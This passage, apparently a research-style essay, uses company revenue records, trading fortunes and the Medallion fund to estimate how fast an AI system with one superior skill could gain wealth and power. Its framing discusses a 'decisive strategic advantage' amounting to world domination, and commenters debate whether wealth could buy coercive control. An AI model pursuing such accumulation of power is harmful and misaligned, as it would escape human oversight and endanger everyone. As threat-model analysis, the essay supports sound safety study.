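# Historical speed limits on turning one advantage into wealth and power

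## What it means for an advantage to compound

People, firms and states have many times turned one strong advantage into great wealth or power, some much faster than others. Their speeds are relevant to how long an AI system would take to become rich or powerful if it were far better than people at one profitable thing, such as picking investments or finding flaws in software. One answer takes the fastest cases on record as a rough ceiling. But those speeds may reflect limits on human organisations, which need not hold for software that runs day and night and that its owner can copy.

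In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme outcome a "decisive strategic advantage". He defined it as "the level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination", as quoted in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023). The level needed changes over time. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be good enough today. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI may progress so continuously that no single step in capability gives such a lead.

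### The growth model

An edge is one advantage, whether a skill, a technology, a position or a secret, that earns more than rivals can earn from the same resources. Size alone is not an edge, so a huge fund that earns the ordinary return has none, while a trader with $10,000 and a reliable way of doubling it has a strong one. An edge compounds when its holder puts the gains back into using it, so that each round of gains is larger than the last. A trader can do this by adding each day's profits to the next day's stake. Some edges hardly allow it. The best surgeon in the world can charge a great deal, but she can't use her fees to perform many more operations herself, so her income is high but flat.

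Two numbers describe the speed of growth. The annual multiple is the factor by which a quantity grows in one year (3x means that it triples), and the doubling time is how long it takes to double at its current rate. Either can be calculated from the other. Something that doubles every three months doubles four times a year, so its annual multiple is 16x. A doubling time of six months is equivalent to 4x a year, and 3x a year is equivalent to a doubling time of about seven and a half months.

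Someone with $1 million needs about ten doublings to reach $1 billion, since ten doublings multiply a sum by 1,024. That takes two and a half years if the money doubles every three months, or ten years if it doubles every year. Starting with $2 million saves only one doubling. After nine doublings the person has about half a billion dollars, so the other half arrives in the last doubling, which takes three months at the faster rate.

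In the simplest model, two things set the doubling time:

growth rate = return on the edge × share of gains reinvested

The return is what the edge earns in a given period on each dollar in use. If it earns 100% a quarter and the holder reinvests everything, the stake doubles every quarter, as in the fast climb. If half the gains go to taxes, dividends or luxuries, the stake grows by 50% a quarter, and the same climb takes about four and a quarter years. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading group's post on the chapter about decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's book, Larks pointed out that people consume more as their income rises, which slows the growth of their wealth. An AI system would not buy luxuries, but it would still have running costs, and probably owners who wanted to be paid.

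Left alone, the formula gives an exponential curve. Real curves flatten, because every edge has a capacity: the amount of money or activity that it can absorb before its return falls to the ordinary level. A dealer who has found an underpriced good can buy only as much of it as other people are selling. One simple way to put capacity into the model is to let the growth rate shrink in proportion to the room that is left:

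growth rate = initial growth rate × (1 − stake ÷ capacity)

The result is an S-shaped curve, which starts out exponential, gains dollars fastest at half of capacity and then levels off. The table shows the growth of $1 million with an initial doubling time of three months, first with no limit and then with a capacity of $1 billion. For simplicity, it sets the ordinary return at zero.

| Time | No limit | Capacity of $1 billion |
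|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $16.0 million | $15.8 million |
| 2 years | $256 million | $204 million |
| 2.5 years | $1.02 billion | $506 million |
| 3 years | $4.1 billion | $804 million |
| 4 years | $65.5 billion | $985 million |

After one year the two stakes differ by less than 2%. Nobody could tell from the first year's accounts whether the ceiling was $1 billion or $1 trillion, so fast early growth is very weak evidence about where growth will end.

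Friction is anything outside the advantage itself that slows its conversion into wealth or power, such as the time it takes to hire people, customers' caution, or a regulator's schedule. One friction, the binding constraint, usually sets the speed at any moment, and easing the others changes little. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives an example from the Covid-19 vaccines. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its final trial results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. A faster laboratory would not have helped the company during those weeks.

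Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, went public in November 2026, and its accounts give a recent example of a company whose growth rate fell as its revenue rose. Its revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Revenue rose to $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The first increase corresponds to a doubling time of about 2.3 months, and the second to about 5.4 months.

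It is hard to say why growth slowed. The company may be nearing the limit of its present products, or it may be short of machines to run them on, but a few slow months could also be noise. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that the main risks Anthropic listed for investors included strong competition and a failure to secure enough computing power. Winning more customers would change little if the company lacks computing power, and more computers would mostly stand idle if it lacks customers.

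The formula also treats the return as fixed, which is the assumption an AI system seems most likely to break. KatjaGrace asked her group why people expect steady growth from invested money but find a sudden explosion plausible for intelligence. A commenter, SilentCal, answered that improving one's own mind would be an entirely new field of investment, and added that modern economic growth, which looks steady to those who live in it, would look explosive to a premodern society. In the formula, gains spent on improving the advantage raise the rate of return as well as the amount invested. If the first doubling took three months and each later one took half as long as the one before, ten doublings would take just under six months, as would a hundred, and only capacity or friction could stop the growth.

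### Revenue, profit, market value, personal wealth and control

Claims about record growth often mix up quantities that can move in opposite directions. Even revenue can mean either booked revenue, which is what a company took in over a past period, or run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows AI companies' announcements, explains that these companies typically calculate run rate by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12. Anthropic gave its run rate at the end of 2025 as about $9 billion, while its booked revenue for 2025 was $4.585 billion, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Both figures can be right, because a growing company's year-end run rate exceeds its booked revenue for that year. If the company grows steadily at an annual multiple of *m*, the ratio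 between the two is ln *m* ÷ (1 − 1/*m*), which is about 1.05 for 10% annual growth, 1.65 at 3x and 2.6 at 10x. Comparing a young company's run rate with an old company's booked revenue therefore makes the young company look relatively larger than it is, especially when it is growing fast. Axios also cautions that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI may measure revenue differently.

Profit can fall while revenue grows rapidly. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose by 47%, but an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million. The model assumes that gains fund growth, so a company making a loss can keep up its pace only with outside capital. Anthropic had plenty. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end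 of September, before a share sale that raised another $81.3 billion. Outside capital lets a company grow faster than the earnings from its advantage would allow, for as long as investors believe in that advantage.

Net profit can mislead even more. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was a one-time charge on convertible notes and similar instruments. Muppidi and Hirsch explain that the notes are debt that will later turn into shares, so they became more valuable as the company did. Because debt is a liability, accountants record that increase as a loss.

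Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and it reflects buyers' expectations of the future. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion on the shares outstanding and about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, a count that includes shares it has promised but not yet issued. On 19 November the first trade was at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The price closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The company had gained and lost about $260 billion of fully diluted value within a day, with no change in the business. In KatjaGrace's reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described an extreme case of the same mechanism: if the world abruptly came to see AI research as the most important thing,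 a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could find itself with 90%. He thought this not too likely, and even then the gain would come from a change in price rather than from compounding.

Personal wealth is what one person owns, and it differs from control. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, each of the seven founders planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the offering, worth $250 million at an assumed price of $74. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the source of their control, a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and no economic rights. A company that the founders own together holds this share. Mint reports that a founder may sell or give away up to 98% of his or her stock before losing a say in how it votes. A founder could therefore give up nearly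 all of a fortune and keep at least a good part of the power over the company, though a separate trust elects the majority of the directors.

Votes in a company are still far from political control, which is the power to compel people who never agreed to anything. It is unclear how much wealth would buy that power. Members of the reading group discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The commenter diegocaleiro thought this requirement too strong, because a small, well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. Christiano disagreed. He thought others were much more likely to take a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to take theirs and get away with it.

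### What a record can show

The fastest cases in history are a selected group, and they may understate how fast growth could be, because a record is only the fastest growth anyone has seen. At most points in the past, a limit set at the record of the time would have been too low. SpaceX, the rocket company, raised $75 billion in June 2026 in what was then the largest initial public offering. Five months later Anthropic passed it, counting base offerings alone.

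The other distortion makes edges look better than they are. Suppose 1,000 traders have exactly the same edge, and each year each trader has an even chance of quadrupling their stake or keeping it unchanged. After five years, about 31 of them have multiplied their money by 1,024, enough to turn $1 million into $1 billion, and about 31 have made nothing. The trader in the middle has gained somewhere between 16-fold and 64-fold. Biographers will write only about the 31 who gained the most, and their readers will conclude that the edge yields 4x a year, when its typical yield is 2x.

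Correcting for this requires a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases, including failures. Base rates for great fortunes and conquests are hard to find, and people often argue without them. In the reading group, a commenter called JoshuaFox offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as examples of a decisive strategic advantage. He reasoned that because a few hundred men had done it twice, under Cortés and then Pizarro, it was no fluke. Two successes show that such a conquest was possible, but how likely it was for a force of that size and equipment also depends on how many similar expeditions failed, which he did not count.

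## How fast companies have grown

Public companies report their sales in good years and bad, so their accounts give a firmer base rate than anyone can work out for conquests. In *Bayes and Base Rates* (2026), Mauboussin and Callahan, who work for an investment arm of Morgan Stanley, measured how fast US public companies grew over five-year periods between 1950 and 2024. They wanted to know how seriously investors should take AI companies' sales forecasts.

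Companies that started with sales of $2–5 billion, in 2024 dollars, supplied 18,897 periods. Their sales grew by 7.0% a year on average, which doubles sales in about ten years. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely results spread around the average, was 10.6 percentage points. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had $3.7 billion of revenue in 2024, and in autumn 2025 it projected $145 billion for 2029. That would require growth of 108% a year for five years, which no company in the group had achieved.

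The projected rate is about 9.5 standard deviations above the average. Growth rates do not follow a bell curve. If they did, a rate that high would be practically impossible. Most companies grow at close to the average rate, but a few are very far from it. About one in a thousand grew by 55–60% a year, enough to multiply sales nine- or tenfold in five years, while a bell curve would predict almost no companies growing that fast.

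Zero successes in 18,897 periods is consistent with a small chance of success. A rule of thumb Mauboussin and Callahan mention divides three by the number of observations, which gives about 1 in 6,300. The evidence is weaker than that, because the periods come from only 2,229 companies. Each company appears about eight times on average, often in windows that share most of their years. Dividing three by the number of companies gives about 1 in 740. The sample also leaves out firms that collapsed and fast growers that bigger companies bought early, because a five-year growth rate can be calculated only for companies that still reported sales five years later.

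The fastest growth on record is slower still for larger companies. OpenAI expected about $13 billion of revenue in 2025 and projected $200 billion for 2030, which is growth of 72.7% a year. In a sample of more than 16,400 periods, no company starting with $6.5 billion or more had grown that fast for five years. The software company Oracle forecast growth of 75% a year for its cloud business, from $10 billion to $166 billion. No company starting with $5.6 billion or more had grown that fast either, though this compares one division with whole firms.

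### Why growth rates narrow with size

Companies that started with $8–12 billion in sales grew 5.7% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points. Both figures were a little lower than in the $2–5 billion group. Averaging partly explains the smaller spread, because good years for some products offset bad years for others. If a company has 16 products of equal size whose growth rates are unrelated, the standard deviation of its growth will be a quarter of any one product's, since the spread of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of things in it.

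Size steadies real companies much less than this. Sales in the larger group are roughly three times those in the smaller one. If all the extra sales came from additional, unrelated products, the standard deviation would fall from 10.6 to about 6, but it falls by only one point. A company's products share its managers, many of its customers and the national economy, and bigger companies often have bigger products rather than more of them.

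Averaging makes both very fast growth and steep decline less common, while limited market size makes only very fast growth less common. To double its sales, a company with $1 billion of sales needs another $1 billion from customers, but a company with $100 billion needs another $100 billion, which few markets can provide.

In May 2026 the researchers answered readers' questions about inflation and which past companies make a fair comparison. The growth rates are not adjusted for inflation. US prices rose by about 7% a year in the 1970s, so a company could match the sample's average growth for that decade without selling anything more. Adjusting for inflation would lower the growth rates of many older cases and make the AI forecasts look more unusual.

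The other question was whether a company with a groundbreaking technology should be compared with ordinary firms. Morgan Stanley's *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (2026) notes that numerous disruptive innovations have appeared since 1950, so the base rates already include companies that benefited from earlier ones. Most of the all-time leaders in sales growth also bought other companies to get there. Acquisitions add sales without anyone selling more, so the record for growth from a company's own advantage must be slower than the raw figures suggest. In OpenAI's favour, the follow-up lists rapid adoption, high one-year growth, and the fast growth of other businesses built on software and similar intangible assets. It concludes that past results do not rule out the projected rates.

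### The fastest companies before the AI labs

In *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* (2025), the research group Epoch AI looked for the fastest revenue growth among US companies over the past fifty years, leaving out companies that grew mainly through mergers. It had no complete database of company revenue and relied largely on answers from AI models, with spot checks by hand, so it may have missed some companies. It found one fast grower outside the United States, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The table converts these cases into doubling times.

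| Company | Revenue | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | under $1 billion to over $10 billion | 2002–2005 | under 11 months |
| Uber | under $1 billion to over $10 billion | 2014–2017 | under 11 months |
| Cheniere Energy | under $1 billion to over $10 billion | 2015–2018 | under 11 months |
| Moderna | under $1 billion to over $10 billion | within three years, with a spike in 2021 | well under 11 months |
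| Gilead Sciences | $11 billion to $25 billion | 2013–2014 | 10 months |
| Cheniere Energy | $16 billion to $33 billion | 2021–2022 | 11.5 months |
| Nvidia | about $28 billion to more than four times that | two years | just under 12 months |
| ByteDance | $10 billion to $100 billion | 2019–2024 | 18 months |
| Tesla, Meta | $10 billion to $100 billion | seven years | 25 months |
| Nvidia, Apple, Amazon | $10 billion to $100 billion | eight years | 29 months |
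| Walmart | $10 billion to $100 billion | nine years | 33 months |
| Google | $10 billion to $100 billion | ten years | 36 months |

The table includes very different kinds of growth. Moderna grew because of a demand shock. Its Covid-19 vaccine gave it an advantage few other companies could match, but the pandemic determined how much governments would buy and for how long. Cheniere, which exports natural gas, benefited from a boom in US gas in the 2010s and a price spike in 2022. A price spike raises revenue even if a company ships little more gas. Cheniere's revenue levelled off and then fell over the following two years.

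Gilead's revenue followed the same path after 2014, for a different reason. The company had a new hepatitis C drug that cured most patients who took it, so its sales reduced the number of future customers. The faster a company sells a product like this, the sooner it runs out of customers.

Google is the clearest case of a lasting edge. Of the four companies that passed $10 billion in revenue within three years, it is the only one that went on to $100 billion. Its revenue was doubling yearly when it reached $10 billion, but the next tenfold increase took ten years. Uber kept its business but grew much more slowly after reaching $10 billion. Eight years later, it had still not reached $100 billion, so its revenue took more than two years to double on average. ByteDance grew about 1.6x a year for five years, the best sustained run from that size on Epoch AI's list.

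Nvidia makes the chips that most AI companies use. Almost all its growth from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue came in two years, and revenue slightly more than doubled in each. A lasting technical lead and a sudden surge in demand drove this growth. It isn't independent evidence about the AI labs' growth, because their spending on computing is a large part of the demand for Nvidia's chips.

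Very fast growth seldom lasted. Epoch AI found only three companies that had more than doubled their revenue in a single year from a base above $10 billion: Nvidia, Gilead and Cheniere. Only Nvidia did it twice. The seven US companies that went from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue grew at a median of 1.3x a year on the way. But six of those seven reached $100 billion in the last fifteen years, which may mean the record is getting easier to beat as the economy grows.

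### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), which works from the company's filing. It grew 9.4x in 2024 and 11.9x in 2025. Quarterly revenue rose from $787 million in the second quarter of 2025, as reported in The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026), to $11.56 billion a year later. That is a 14.7x increase, so revenue doubled every 3.1 months on average over the year. The fastest cases in Epoch AI's list, apart from Moderna, took about three times as long to double.

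Growth varied considerably around the average, as the next table of quarterly revenue shows. Anthropic reported totals for the first half, the first nine months and the whole of 2025, so most of the quarterly figures for that year come from subtraction and are approximate.

| Quarter | Revenue | Multiple of previous quarter | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | | |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | 2.1x | 2.8 months |
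| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 1.8x | 3.7 months |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | 1.5x | 5.3 months |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 2.3x | 2.5 months |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 2.4x | 2.3 months |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 1.5x | 5.4 months |

Growth had slowed just as much at the end of 2025 and then picked up again, so the slow third quarter of 2026 is weak evidence that the climb is ending. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) expected a recovery in the fourth quarter. Later figures are mixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that Anthropic's run rate rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion a month later. At that pace it doubles every 5.3 months, the same as in the third quarter. But press reports had put the run rate at $65 billion at the end of July, so growth seems to have sped up, from only 9%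 over August and September together to 14% in October alone.

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which relies on an unnamed person familiar with the figures. Revenue had grown nearly threefold in a year, which implies a doubling time of seven to eight months, and nearly 50% in the latest quarter, which implies just over five. Growth then seems to have stalled. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts the run rate at the end of November at about $50 billion, unchanged in two months, and quarterly performance nearly 20% below the company's own projections. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that the $50 billion figure was revised down from about $70 billion, partly because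 of different accounting. Neither EconoTimes nor Blake is a strong source, and a private company's run rate is less reliable than a public company's audited accounts.

The two labs also count sales through cloud providers differently. When a customer buys Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the provider keeps a share. Anthropic books the full amount the customer pays (gross accounting) and lists the provider's share as a sales and marketing cost, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains. OpenAI books only what it receives from the provider (net accounting). If a customer spent $100 and the provider kept $20, Anthropic would show $100 of revenue and OpenAI $80, though their profit would be the same.

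*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026. Even if cloud providers received all of it, net accounting would lower the half-year's revenue of $16.3 billion by at most roughly 19%, or about one month of growth at Anthropic's pace. The choice of accounting method can change which lab looks larger when two are close, but it can't explain a 14.7-fold rise.

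### Growth and outside money

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026, The Tribune reports, and it still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on that date. Mowshowitz concludes that the company has spent very little money. Comparing the two figures is crude, but it suggests that Anthropic used up roughly $10 billion of outside capital while reaching sales of more than $11 billion a quarter. Its listing in November raised about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and business partners including Nvidia and Google planned to invest another $26 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

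The money still mattered. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing that it must order before it knows how much customers will buy. Suppliers probably would not have signed such contracts with a company that had only $10 billion in the bank.

OpenAI depends on investors more directly. Its operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, slightly more than its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Part of the loss comes from research on later models, and the loss has been shrinking relative to sales. But any company with enough outside money can grow by selling below cost, so rapid sales growth alone doesn't prove that OpenAI has an edge. Anthropic's results are better evidence of an edge, because it made a small operating profit in the second quarter and only a small loss in the third.

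### Whether the labs have a lasting edge

Moderna and Gilead also looked unstoppable at their peaks, before their sales fell, and it is too early to know whether the AI labs' revenue will last. There is evidence on both sides. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers now spend about nine times what they did a year earlier. Total revenue over the last twelve months rose about 13-fold. If the retention figure covers all customers, roughly two-thirds of the latest revenue came from people who were already buying a year ago. Customers don't usually increase their spending that much on a product that doesn't work.

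But those customers could leave quickly. Franzen writes that usage-based sales made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and that much of its revenue comes without long-term commitments. Five customers account for about a quarter of revenue, according to Financial Express. Mint reports an estimate from the prospectus that 5–7% of revenue in 2026 came from customers who were breaking the company's terms of service. These probably include other AI labs that train their own models on Claude's answers, so some of the revenue may come from rivals copying Anthropic's advantage.

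Anthropic overtook OpenAI during 2026, and then OpenAI regained momentum with new models and steep price cuts. Each lab's advantage over the other looks short-lived, but the technology's advantage over older ways of writing software or answering questions looks much more durable. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) therefore adds the two companies' run rates together, so that business moving from one to the other doesn't count as growth. The combined run rate was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. It roughly tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew 3.5x in under eight months of 2026.

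Two others at Epoch AI, You and Bye, offer two readings of the acceleration. It may be a single step, in which AI agents that write software became good enough to sell widely around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and growth will fade once most programmers have them. ChatGPT is a precedent. OpenAI's revenue was about $28 million in 2022, its run rate passed $1 billion in 2023 after the chatbot's launch, and growth fell back to 3x in 2024. Alternatively, each new level of ability may open a new market before revenue from the last one levels off. Total growth could then stay fast for as long as the models improve enough to keep opening markets.

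In autumn 2025 Epoch AI roughly estimated that OpenAI could capture about $220 billion a year with its current and near-term products. It assumed that these could make remote-compatible work 10% more productive, that such work accounts for about 20% of the world's $110 trillion economy, and that OpenAI could capture a tenth of the gain. The latest run rates of the two labs add up to about $131 billion, more than half that amount. If their market were still the one Epoch AI described, they would now be at the stage where growth starts to slow. But the assumptions are guesses, and the models of late 2026 can do much more than the products the estimate covered.

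The newest figures are weak evidence that growth is slowing. The two labs' combined run rate rose from $105 billion in August to about $131 billion by the end of October, which implies a doubling time of roughly nine months, compared with about five and a half in 2025. Each lab's run rate rose by about a quarter, so neither accounts for the slowdown alone.

### Whether base rates set a limit

Mauboussin and Callahan treat a base rate as a starting belief that new results should revise, not as a limit. The revision follows Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on evidence, and one exceptional year can outweigh a very low starting probability. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 company in 2,000 can double its sales every year for five years, that half of these long-run growers triple their sales in the first year, and that only 1 in 10,000 other companies does so. Out of 20 million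 companies, 10,000 would be long-run growers, and 5,000 of them would triple their sales in the first year, along with about 2,000 other companies. A company that had just tripled its sales would then have about a 70% chance of being a long-run grower. If 1 in 1,000 other companies tripled their sales, the chance would drop to 20%.

The forecast therefore depends on how often companies that will soon fade have a year like that. Epoch AI's search gives only weak evidence, because it found just four cases where revenue more than doubled in a year from above $10 billion. Nvidia's revenue doubled again after its first such year, while Gilead's and Cheniere's levelled off and declined.

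Results since the forecasts have made it much more likely that Anthropic will grow by 108% a year for five years. Its 2025 revenue puts it in the $2–5 billion group, where no company had grown that fast, and doing so would take about $178 billion of revenue in 2030. If the fourth quarter of 2026 equals the third, revenue for 2026 will be about $50 billion. Anthropic could then reach $178 billion by growing 37% a year, not much faster than the typical company on the way from $10 billion to $100 billion. Even if its sales never rise above October's pace of $81 billion a year, its five-year average growth would be about 78% a year, well above the 55–60% that about one company in a thousand reached.

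OpenAI would need to grow roughly 50% a year to get from a run rate of $50 billion to its projected $145 billion in 2029, but its run rate has been flat for two months. Even so, if its fourth-quarter revenue at least matches its third, OpenAI will earn more than twice its 2025 revenue in the last three quarters of 2026 alone. It would then join Nvidia, Gilead and Cheniere among the companies whose revenue has more than doubled in a year from above $10 billion.

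Mauboussin and Callahan's figures help estimate the chance that a particular company will grow at some rate, whereas a speed limit concerns the fastest company that will ever exist. If each of the 2,229 companies in the sample had had an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of doubling every year for five years, the chance that at least one would do it would have been about two in three. Investors were right to doubt OpenAI's forecast in 2025, but the same data don't show that no company could grow so fast.

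Growth tends to slow as companies get larger, and the labs have not shown otherwise. Anthropic grew fastest before its revenue passed $12 billion a quarter, and ten months of fast growth in 2026 can't show what happens at several hundred billion dollars a year. If the labs' combined revenue kept tripling every year, You and Bye calculate, it would equal the whole current world economy in about six years. They do not offer this as a forecast. Growth at that rate must slow within a few years unless AI enlarges the economy.

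## How fast fortunes have been made

The fastest-growing companies have made some of their owners very rich, but people also make fortunes by trading. A trader who makes $1 million has it in cash and can put it straight into the next trade. A founder's wealth is mostly shares, whose price already reflects the growth that buyers expect. Founders can therefore become billionaires before their companies have earned a billion dollars, and they can lose most of their fortune while the business carries on as before.

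### How fast a trading edge can compound

A trader with an edge who stakes everything on each bet will eventually lose it all, while one who stakes very little will hardly get richer. In a 1956 paper, which *Optimal allocation using the Sortino ratio* (2020) revisits, John Kelly worked out what share of her money a gambler should stake to make it grow as fast as possible in the long run. For an even-money bet, that share is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, so a gambler who wins 55% of the time should stake 10% of her money each time. Her money then typically grows by about 0.5% per bet and doubles about every 140 bets.

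Kelly's rule sets a speed limit on how fast a gambler can build a fortune, at least if the gambler can bet any amount at the same odds. *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios in Continuous Time* (2019) cites a 1961 proof by Leo Breiman that a gambler who follows the rule reaches a distant target in the shortest average time. Edward Thorp used the rule to size his blackjack bets in Nevada and later to manage money on Wall Street.

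Traders usually measure an edge by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return above what cash earns, divided by the volatility (the standard deviation of yearly returns). A strategy that beats cash by 20% a year with a volatility of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of 2. The trader then chooses the leverage, meaning the size of the positions as a multiple of her own money:

growth rate above cash = leverage × average return − leverage² × volatility² ÷ 2

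The last term is the growth lost to fluctuations. Losing 50% and then gaining 50% leaves 75% of the original sum, and the loss grows disproportionately with larger swings. Growth is fastest when leverage equals the average return divided by the square of the volatility. The growth rate at that point is S²/2, where S is the Sharpe ratio. This is a logarithmic rate, so money growing at a rate of 2 multiplies by e², or about 7.4, in a year.

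| Sharpe ratio | Highest long-run annual multiple | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13x | 5.5 years |
| 1 | 1.6x | 17 months |
| 2 | 7.4x | 4 months |
| 3 | 90x | under 2 months |

*Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment* (2021) points out that the highest possible growth rate rises with the square of the Sharpe ratio, so modest improvements in skill matter a great deal. A gambler who wins 55% of her even-money bets would have a Sharpe ratio of about 2 if she made 400 independent bets a year.

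Few people could stand to bet this way. With a Sharpe ratio of 2, a trader who bets the full Kelly amount has about a one-in-six chance of losing money in any given year. Betting half as much cuts that to about one in fifteen and still gives 4.5x a year. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) describes this "half Kelly" as common practice, mainly because traders overestimate their edges. Betting twice the Kelly amount reduces long-run growth to zero, so a trader who sizes her bets as if her average return were double what it really is will make nothing in the long run.

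Leverage can quickly undo rapid growth. Situational Awareness, a fund that invested heavily in technology, had grown to $45 billion and then lost 67% in July 2026, according to News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026), which relays reports by CNBC. Its leverage reportedly reached 400%. If that means its positions were worth four times its capital, a fall of about 17% in their prices would have been enough to cause the loss. The fund had to sell most of its listed shares, some at a discount, to repay its banks.

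### The Medallion fund

Medallion, a fund at Renaissance Technologies, the firm James Simons founded, has the longest public record of a strong trading edge. Its computers trade on short-term patterns in prices. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* reports that the fund's returns averaged 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018, and that it never lost money before fees in those 31 years. Bradford Cornell, the professor in the title, put the compound return at 63.3% a year in a short 2020 paper and found nothing that could explain it.

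Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, objected that nobody's money had compounded at Medallion's 63.2% a year. The fund began 1988 with $20 million, which would have become $78 trillion by the end of 2018 at that rate. Its total trading profit was a little over $100 billion. Medallion held about $5.2 billion from 2002 to 2009 and about $10 billion from 2010 to 2018, paying out its profits each year. Guo and Liu therefore assumed that these payouts earned nothing further, and arrived at 31.8% a year. That is too low for an investor who reinvested the payouts profitably elsewhere, but it is a fair measure of how fast Medallion's own edge could compound money.

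The table gives Guo and Liu's compound rates beside the average of the yearly returns they list.

| Period | Size at start | Average yearly return | Compound rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2001 | $20 million | 53% | 51.8% | 20 months |
| 2002–2009 | $5.2 billion | 81% | 28.5% | 2.8 years |
| 2010–2018 | $10 billion | 72% | 24.8% | 3.1 years |

The Medallion fund earned higher returns after 2001 than before, but its money compounded far more slowly because most of the profit could no longer be reinvested. From 2010 to 2018 the fund earned about $64 billion and ended no larger than it started.

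Medallion's yearly returns had a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points, so its Sharpe ratio before fees was roughly 2. At the growth rate given by the Kelly criterion, $20 million would have reached $10 billion in just over three years. Medallion first held that much in 2010, 22 years after it started, and that included money added by outside investors. Caution and fees probably explain part of the gap. The fund may also have become more skilful over time, as it made nothing in 1989.

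Simons's own wealth grew more slowly still. Guo and Liu assumed that he owned 70% of the fund at the start, a stake worth $14 million, and compared that with the $26.2 billion he had made by 2020, including his gifts to charity. That is growth of 25.6% a year, which doubles a fortune about every three years.

Renaissance kept Medallion small because only a little money can go into each short-term trade, according to The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry*. These trades are the most likely to make a profit, since prices stray furthest from their proper level over short periods. Renaissance's funds for outside investors hold positions for longer, and Cornell found their returns "relatively mundane", Institutional Investor reported. One of them, Renaissance Institutional Equities, had gained 4.5% in 2026 by the end of July, according to News Anyway. Renaissance's people and computers evidently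 can't match Medallion's returns on trades that absorb more money. D.E. Shaw, another computer-driven firm, long returned profits to clients to stop its funds from growing too big, though it paused the practice after a strong 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *DE Shaw pauses cash returns despite double-digit gains in 2025* (2026).

### Why capacity ends compounding

A trader who wants to buy a lot of a stock splits the purchase into many small orders, and the price rises while they go through. This market impact follows a rule called the square-root law:

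price movement = c × σ × √(Q ÷ V)

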